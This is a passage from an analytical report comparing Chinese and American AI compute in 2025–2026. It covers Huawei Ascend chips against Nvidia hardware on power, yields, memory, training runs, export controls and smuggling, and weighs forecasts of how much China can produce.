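Memory imposes a separate limit, because a chip can multiply numbers only as fast as its memory supplies them. The weaker Ascend 910C has faster memory relative to its computing speed than Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200. It reads 3.2 TB a second and performs 780 trillion operations a second, or about 4 bytes for every thousand operations, compared with about 3 for the B200. But the 910C takes 40 milliseconds to read its whole memory, while the B200 takes only 24. Blablová and Rahman (2025) argue in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that this read time is the measure that matters for jobs such as updating every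 parameter.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched a 384-chip machine in March 2025, usually known by the name of the cloud service that runs on it, CloudMatrix 384. It fills 16 racks, twelve with Ascend 910C chips and four with switches. Nvidia's closest product at the time was the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The figures below come from analysts at SemiAnalysis, as tabulated in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations, here on 16-bit numbers.

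| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Speed per chip, petaFLOP per second | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Total speed, petaFLOP per second | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Power, kilowatts | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Kilowatts per petaFLOP per second | 0.81 | 1.86 | 2.3 |

Dividing power by speed gives energy per operation, so Huawei's machine uses 2.3 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same calculation. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the power at 4.1 times Nvidia's and the energy per operation at 2.5 times, presumably because it uses a slightly different power budget. Most of the extra energy use comes from the chip. According to Blablová and Rahman's specifications, the 910C does about half as much calculation per watt as the B200. The larger network accounts for the rest.

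A 1 GW Nvidia cluster would have about 6,900 racks, with 497,000 chips and a total speed of 1.24 million petaFLOP per second. Matching that speed would take 4,140 Huawei CloudMatrix systems, which hold 1.6 million chips and draw 2.3 GW, or 2.5 GW using the SemiAnalysis ratio. Cooling the buildings would increase both clusters' power use by roughly the same proportion.

Electricity at this level is a minor expense. Tom's Hardware quotes a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, so 2.3 GW would cost $1.1 billion a year. Power for the Nvidia cluster on an American grid would cost about $0.8 billion a year at Rabobank's figure of 9 to 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The difference is less than 1 per cent of the $33 billion or more that a gigawatt site costs to build. Patel and colleagues concluded that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints", and these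 figures support that conclusion for the 2025 machines. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reports that Huawei had put more than 750 of the systems into use by August 2026. Together they would draw only about 0.4 GW.

### The 2026 machines

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. Huawei's competing system is the Atlas 950, which uses a new chip, the Ascend 950DT. Huawei says each 64-chip cabinet reaches 31.1 petaFLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and 58.8 on 8-bit numbers, at about 100 kilowatts. A thousand cabinets would therefore draw about 100 MW and reach 31,100 petaFLOP per second at 16 bits and 58,800 at 8 bits. Nvidia says a 100 MW Rubin site reaches 160,000 and 700,000.

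The 8-bit figures matter because developers increasingly train with shorter, less exact numbers, which need less circuitry and less memory traffic. The table gives energy per operation in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The 8-bit figure for the 2025 Nvidia rack uses an estimate from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor. The 910C has no comparable 8-bit mode, so its figure is the same in both rows.

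| | Nvidia | Huawei | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 machines, 16-bit | 0.81 | 1.86 | 2.3 |
| 2025 machines, 8-bit | 0.40 | 1.86 | 4.6 |
| 2026 machines, 16-bit | 0.63 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 2026 machines, 8-bit | 0.14 | 1.7 | 12 |

The penalty has more than doubled in both formats. Nvidia moved to a 3nm process, fitted 40 per cent more processing units on the chip, ran them 25 per cent faster and doubled the width of the circuits that handle 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Huawei focused instead on memory and links, which are faster in the 950DT than in the 910C, but the 950DT is slower at 16 bits (0.49 petaFLOP per second against 0.78).

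The 2026 rows are rougher than the 2025 ones because both companies supplied their own numbers and measured different things. Nvidia's figure covers a whole site of its own design. Huawei's covers a cabinet of chips but leaves out the switch cabinets. Xu planned one switch cabinet for every four cabinets of chips, so the true penalty may be higher. But Huawei's 100 kilowatts per cabinet may be closer to a ceiling than to typical use. If a cabinet drew 60 kilowatts, the 8-bit penalty would fall from 12 to 7, still well above the 4.6 of a year earlier. Huawei also has its own 8-bit format, which Xu describes as nearly as exact as 16-bit. A developer who trusted that format would face a penalty of only 2.7 against a rival who stuck to 16 bits. But the rival can switch to 8 bits too, and Chu and colleagues say Nvidia designed Rubin assuming that most developers will.

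Matching 1 GW of Rubin chips, or 400,000 chips, would take 5 GW of Atlas 950 cabinets with 3.3 million chips at 16 bits, or 12 GW with 7.6 million chips at 8 bits. China's grid could carry 12 GW, since it met 50 GW of extra peak load in a single year. Matching a 10 GW build-out, the size of OpenAI's 2025 plan, would take about 119 GW at 8 bits, more than the 72 GW that Chinese officials expect all computing to add to demand by 2030. Using more power to make up for weaker chips cost almost nothing in 2025, but it could strain even China if American firms build at the scale they have announced. However, China would run out of chips long before it ran out of power.

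Huawei's plans would not close the gap soon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, the company aims to sell the Ascend 980 in 2029 with an 8-bit speed of 7.2 petaFLOP per second, less than half the 17.5 that Rubin already reaches.

The machine is also smaller than the one Huawei announced. Xu promised up to 8,192 chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each, but Huawei's product page lists up to 1,024 chips with 96 gigabytes each. The Atlas 950 on show in Shanghai in the summer of 2026 had 1,024 chips, and 陶 reports that it could grow to 8,192.

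### Light, copper and faults

Nvidia's rack uses copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but carry fast signals only a short way. Xu says they can join two cabinets at most. Huawei needs several times as many chips for the same speed, so its machine fills many cabinets, which only optical fibre can connect. Each end of a fibre needs a transceiver, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back. A CloudMatrix 384 has 6,912 transceivers, 18 for each chip. Matching the 1 GW Nvidia cluster would take nearly 29 million transceivers. Nvidia designed an optical machine with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it, according to Patel and colleagues, because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

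Huawei began by making telecoms equipment and knows optics well. Xu says its engineers made optical links 100 times more reliable and that traffic on a failing link switches to a spare within about 100 billionths of a second, too quickly for the software to detect. He offered no measurements from customers' machines. The bigger machine does have an advantage, since 384 chips on fast links can hold a larger share of a model than 72 can, and less of the traffic has to cross the slower network outside.

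More chips also mean more breakdowns. 陶 recalls that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day. At the same rate per chip, a run on 500,000 chips would stop every six minutes, and one on 1.6 million every two. After a stop, engineers reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. Neither of these larger runs could make progress that way, so the software has to replace failed chips while the rest keep running.

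Some faults do not stop the run, and these can do more harm. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes jobs that hang without an error message, training that drifts off course, and chips that occasionally give wrong answers without warning. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs some of the largest clusters in China. Zheng, Wang and colleagues found in *SDCs in the Wild* that engineers often cannot tell such silent errors from software bugs and that the industry's standard tests miss some of the faulty chips. Nvidia's customers have these problems too, but a country that needs three or eight times as many chips has them more often.

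### Software and the share of peak speed

Programmers rarely write instructions for an AI chip directly. They use a library of ready-made operations. Nvidia introduced its library, CUDA, in 2007, and Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that developers found CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei was sending engineers to help large customers move their code to CANN.

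*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) reports that its developers trained and served the model, which understands and generates images, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. A Huawei tool redirected most calls from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, so they could leave much of the code alone. But they had to rebuild the part that decodes images, which relied on a package with no Ascend version, and the part that runs the model's experts, which was written for GPUs in a programming language called Triton.

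Huawei has tried to speed up such work by publishing its code. In February 2026 it announced that CANN was fully open-source and supported Triton, PyTorch (the most common toolkit for building models) and vLLM (a popular program for running them). By August some 3,500 developers were contributing each month, according to 陶. Yet the *Intern Lumina U2* team was still replacing a Triton component by hand that autumn. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend edition of vLLM is a separate, fast-changing program that rewrites large parts of the original and, depending on the version, matches only some of its features. Developers who use Ascend have to repeat this kind of work each time model designs change.

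These troubles lower the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. A single Ascend chip looks respectable. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. They infer that the 910C reached about 80 per cent of its peak, based on 60 per cent of the H100's theoretical speed. In practice H100s reach only 70 to 75 per cent of that speed. If DeepSeek compared the chips' actual speeds, the 910C reached only about 58 per cent of its own peak.

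Whole training runs reach a much smaller share of peak speed. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, which relies on a Chinese article, reports that Meituan got just over 30 per cent when it trained LongCat-2.0, after its own engineering had raised the figure by half. If an Nvidia cluster reaches 40 per cent, matching a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would take 2.1 million Ascend 910Cs and 3.1 GW, rather than 1.6 million and 2.3 GW.

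### Models trained on Chinese chips

Until 2026, Chinese developers had a poor record of training models on domestic chips. More than 90 per cent of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 used Western chips in training, by Blablová and Rahman's count. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference.

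The next attempts were smaller or partial. In January 2026 the start-up Zhipu said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, from start to finish on Huawei servers, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다*. In June a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines an existing model and needs far less compute than pre-training, which builds one from random numbers. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

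Later that month, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reported that the company had done its full training run on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning clusters of specialised AI chips. The run covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, according to the report. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan has not named the maker, but XYZ Labs reports that outsiders infer the chip is the Ascend 910C from technical details such as its memory.

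Meituan's engineers joined up to 48 machines at a time with fast links and used a slower network between these groups, according to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*. Because each chip had so little memory, they also divided a large table of word patterns among the chips, adding a sixth way of splitting the work to the usual five.

Training LongCat-2.0 took roughly 10^25 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The model activates about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. Ascend 910Cs at 30 per cent of peak would need about half a million chip-days, or ten days on 50,000 chips. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days". It may have counted each half of the double 910C separately, or included experiments and later stages of training. Otherwise,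 the run averaged well below 30 per cent of peak. The total is modest by American standards, since a hundred thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak would perform 35 times as many operations.

The model was competitive, though not the best. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Meituan reports that it scored 59.5 per cent, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6 and well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2. It trailed on graduate-level science questions.

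China Telecom followed in December 2026 with Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, according to Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*. Its engineers adapted the model's design to the chips, which are relatively weak at some kinds of calculation, and raised training speed by 15 to 30 per cent. ByteDance has also pre-trained a family of open models on Chinese chips.

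These runs show that about 50,000 Chinese chips can reliably train a large model, so the 2025 view that Ascend chips were only for inference is out of date. Matching one gigawatt of Blackwell chips in a single run would take about thirty times as many, and nobody has shown that faults and network traffic stay manageable at that scale.

### Why inference is easier

A finished model can run as thousands of separate copies, each using a few dozen or a few hundred chips and serving its own users. The copies don't have to exchange results, so weak links between groups of chips hardly matter. If a chip fails, one copy stops and the system sends its users to another, so the cluster loses a little capacity but keeps running.

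The work also has two stages with different hardware needs. The chips first read the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but little memory speed, and then write the answer one token at a time, which needs fast memory above all. Huawei sells a version of the Ascend 950 with cheaper, slower memory for reading and keeps the 950DT for writing and training, so that its scarcest component, fast memory, goes to the work that needs it most.

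On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses for inference on Ascend chips. Global Times reports that, with prompts of about 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds and each Ascend card earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. A 910C's share of a CloudMatrix system's power is about 1.5 kilowatts, so its electricity costs around 8 cents an hour. A card that used ten times the power would still make money at those prices.

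Weaker chips handle inference more easily than training, but even at 4-bit precision, which suits inference, an Atlas 950 cabinet needs about 12 times as much energy per operation as a Rubin site. Still, the owner of weaker chips can use nearly all of them for inference, even in training that relies on repeated attempts at problems. Separate copies of the model can make the attempts on Ascend chips while a smaller cluster of better chips updates it.

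### Training across several sites

Several smaller sites can also share a single training run, so the power doesn't all have to be in one place. Data parallelism suits this best, since each site holds a full copy of the model and exchanges only its proposed changes to the parameters. For a model the size of LongCat-2.0, those changes come to 3.2 TB at two bytes per parameter, which would take about 2.6 seconds to send over a fibre connection carrying 10 trillion bits a second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds 13 per cent to its length, or less if the chips keep calculating during the exchange.

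Tensor parallelism would not work over such distances, because chips that share a layer have to exchange results many times in every step. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, over 2,000 times the 2.1 microseconds that Xu gives for links inside an Atlas machine. Each site therefore still needs a large, tightly linked cluster of its own.

Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. Its researchers also published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small models, this cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging wastes more of their work as the number of sites grows.

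Spreading a training run across several sites saves neither chips nor energy per operation, so it does little for a country whose main shortage is chips. It helps the United States more, because American firms have the chips but struggle to find several gigawatts of power in one place. China would gain by using it to pool chips from different developers. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, a thousand times what LongCat-2.0 seems to have needed. But dozens of developers share those chips and use many of them for inference.

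## How many AI chips can an energy-rich country obtain?

China has the power to run far more AI chips than it can make or buy. Huawei, its largest AI chip maker, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, as in a CloudMatrix system, the chips from both years would together draw about 3.5 GW, which China's grid could easily supply. Huawei's 2026 chips will have the combined speed of about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

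### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on the wafer, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. The factory then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies and tests them. A packaging plant mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, on a base that connects them with thousands of fine wires. SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, takes about three months for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

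American and allied export controls restrict this chain in several places:

- The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which it does not ship to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, each of which adds cost and another chance of error. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at about the equivalent of 5nm until at least the end of the decade.
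- TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for companies in mainland China.
- Since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the advanced kinds.
- Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of finished chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, though it has since loosened this rule.

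### How yield limits output

Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. The chance that a die has no defects is e^(−dA), where d is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area, so large dies fail much more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of these chips work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work on the same production line. The table extends the example to the dies in Huawei's AI chips, using a standard approximation for how many fit on a wafer.

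| Die | Area, mm² | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Largest printable size, roughly | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Each Ascend chip contains two of these dies, so one wafer would produce 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. The 950 is slower than the 910C, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took the 950's lower speed as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful AI chips. He was probably right, and shrinking the die was a sensible response.

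Estimates of SMIC's actual yield are low. Blablová and Rahman cited reports of yields below 50 per cent at 7nm, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. According to Financial News (2026), Goldman Sachs puts SMIC's yield on advanced wafers at 23 per cent in 2026 and expects it to reach 50 per cent in 2030 and 75 per cent in 2035. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 26 per cent at 7nm in September 2026, according to Live Trading News' *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

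For *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process and judged that the process would not be viable for data-centre chips, because yields on such large dies would be too low. Epoch AI reports that Huawei uses the same process for the 950, which was in mass production by early 2026. Poor yields have evidently made these chips expensive but have not prevented their production.

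Yield has not been the main limit on the number of chips, either. At Goldman's 23 per cent yield, a wafer would give 33 working dies, enough for about 16 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million 950s, which would need about 65,000 wafers, or 5,400 a month. Early in the year, Nikkei's sources put China's total advanced capacity at under 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 60,000 for SMIC alone. Phone chips and other AI companies need some of that capacity, but more than enough would remain for the 950s.

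### Why memory limits it more

An Ascend 910C carries 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Before the American ban took effect, Huawei and other Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Patel and colleagues calculated that this is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Most of the stockpile is gone. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of it, or 10.4 million stacks, and that a fifth of all chips fail in packaging, which wastes their memory. It estimates that Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would make 350,000 chips, of which 280,000 would work. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026.

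Two Chinese companies, CXMT and the smaller XMC, have begun making high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that they can supply enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Together, those chips would be about as fast as 120,000 H100s, or 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei has increased its chip output with the 950PR, a version for processing prompts that uses slower memory, which China can make in large quantities.

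| Huawei's estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign memory | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

A third of the chips and more than two fifths of the compute therefore depend on foreign memory. The split is uncertain, especially the smuggled share, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors.

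Prices also point to a shortage of memory. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,300) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. Epoch AI gives a similar price, roughly $40,000, for Nvidia's B300, which is almost seven times as fast at 4 bits. A Chinese buyer therefore pays about six times as much as an Nvidia customer for the same calculation, up from a little over twice in Aschenbrenner's 2024 estimate.

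### How many chips has China made?

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them slower versions designed to comply with export controls. Chinese production in 2024 and 2025 relied heavily on Taiwan. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through a Chinese firm called Sophgo, despite the sanctions. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies this way, enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, which is more than all the Ascend chips it is thought to have made in those two years. They also reported that every 910B and 910C the US government and TechInsights had acquired contained TSMC dies.

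Forecasters disagreed widely about Huawei's output in 2025 and less so about 2026:

| Ascend chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. The lowest of these estimates now look wrong. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, the market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. To match Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei would have to deliver another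 930,000 in the second half of 2026, a steep increase, although production can exceed deliveries.

McGuire intended his aggressive case for Huawei's output to be implausibly generous, but within a year it matched Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. American officials and analysts have underestimated Chinese output before and could do so again. The error made little difference to the comparison with Nvidia, however. Even the aggressive case put Huawei at only 5 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2025, falling to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia was increasing both the number and the speed of its chips.

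Huawei will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) wrote in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. But Eric Xu acknowledged that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand even inside China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

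### Buying chips abroad

Imports could add more compute than Chinese factories if the US and Chinese governments allowed them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has better memory. Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has considered applications case by case, according to *Huawei-Aktie*. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change would cut the performance gap between controlled and freely exportable chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. McGuire warned that three million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. That would have been more than three times Huawei's entire output in 2026.

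Few H200s have reached China. ServerNews reports that Nvidia shipped small batches in its second quarter, and that these brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. One reason is that Beijing has been pushing companies towards domestic chips. Companies must ask permission to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and officials have told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by Live Trading News.

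McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones. That now looks less likely, because Washington has since offered something better and imports are still tiny. Xu's explanation is that Chinese chips are slower but their supply is guaranteed. Accepting slower chips is reasonable for a government that fears being cut off, but it would set back one trying to maximise compute as fast as possible.

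By IDC's count, Nvidia still had 34 per cent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026. That was 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year before. Huang had earlier said Nvidia's share in China was zero. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones.

Smuggling has been a major source of AI chips for China. In a report listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Epoch AI used investigative reports, sale contracts and photographs as evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and of chips on sale inside China. The range is wide partly because the same chips can appear in both sets of evidence. Trade statistics give some independent support. China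 recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smugglers also bring in memory. Patel and colleagues described a chain in which Samsung's distributor sells memory to a design company, which has it packaged with a cheap processor so that it no longer counts as bare memory. Chinese buyers then melt the weak solder to recover the memory. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as its domestic suppliers provided, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

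Chinese companies can also rent chips. American rules let them use Nvidia's best ones through cloud providers, with no limit per customer, and nobody outside the providers knows how much they use, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes smuggling and renting as partial solutions that tighter American policy could close off. Renting also makes no use of China's surplus electricity, because the chips run on another country's grid.

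Energy-rich countries without a chip industry depend even more on the US government. In 2025, the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. McGuire calculated that these chips would provide half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

### Shares of the world's compute

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Its May 2025 count gave the United States about three quarters and China 15 per cent, but that count covered the performance of known GPU clusters, so the difference does not show that China's share fell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives another estimate, which counts chips by owner and leaves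 out smuggled ones.

The smuggling estimate offers a rough check. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, the country had about two million at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million, which would make China's share 12 per cent.

Some of that compute sits idle. Live Trading News reports that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found data centres in western China using as little as 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity because of weak demand, distance from users and poor transmission. China's compute is also less concentrated. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

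### What would 27 million H100s take?

A target of 27 million H100-equivalents, based on comparisons with the Manhattan Project, shows how different the power and chip constraints are. An Ascend 910C has about 76 per cent of an H100's 16-bit speed, so meeting the target would take about 36 million 910Cs. At 1.46 kilowatts each, they would draw 52 GW before cooling.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger, a working site, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 57 GW, so 50 GW is about right and perhaps a little low.

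China could supply the 52 GW the chips would need. Over a year, that would be 456 TWh, or 4.3 per cent of the electricity China generated in 2025. In China's own plans, each gigawatt of constant demand needs 4.4 GW of new capacity. At that ratio, the chips would need about 230 GW of new power stations, as much as China was building every eight or nine months in 2026.

Making 36 million 910Cs would take about 24 years at the rate Huawei will make chips in 2026. They would also need as much memory as 288 million of the older 16-gigabyte stacks hold, 22 times the stockpile China built up before the ban. The 910C is also poorly suited to a long build-out because most of those made so far relied on TSMC dies and Korean memory. China can make the 950 domestically, but using it would raise the target to about 53 million chips drawing 84 GW.

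Huawei would need 31 years at its 2026 rate to produce 27 million H100-equivalents. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Cambricon and Baidu, also make AI chips. If every chip in IDC's count that Nvidia did not sell was Chinese and as fast as Huawei's, China's output would be about 2.3 times Huawei's, and reaching 27 million would still take 13 years. Nvidia would need 14 months at its 2026 rate.

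### Could output grow fast enough?

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that China may not stay at its 2026 rate, since Chinese industries have often expanded faster than outsiders expected. Beijing wants to raise output at 7nm and 5nm from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which relies on Nikkei's sources. Some of those sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, was due to reach several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also equipping its own factories.

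Investors also expect growth. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* noted that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850 per cent in the first half of 2026 and that CXMT's shares rose 466 per cent on their debut. It also mentioned a report that a state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography machines, which would help China add older kinds of production line without foreign suppliers. These machines would not by themselves provide EUV, which Epoch AI does not expect China to master until after 2030.

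Goldman is more cautious about wafers. It forecasts that China's supply at 7nm and below will grow 46 per cent a year through 2035, reaching 410,000 wafers a month against demand of 619,000, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). That growth rate implies only about 10,000 a month in 2025, far below the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to reach by the end of that year. The two figures agree if Goldman counts only the working part of each wafer, since 23 per cent of 45,000 is about 10,000. Meanwhile, the world's total AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's count, partly because each wafer now carries more compute.

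More wafers would not help without more memory, and even the pessimistic forecasts for memory assume very fast expansion. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory grows twentyfold, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It also expects Huawei's share of that memory to fall from 75 to 65 per cent as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. Huawei would then produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 from Chinese high-bandwidth memory, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The estimate excludes chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's output in 2026, so Huawei's total could be noticeably higher.

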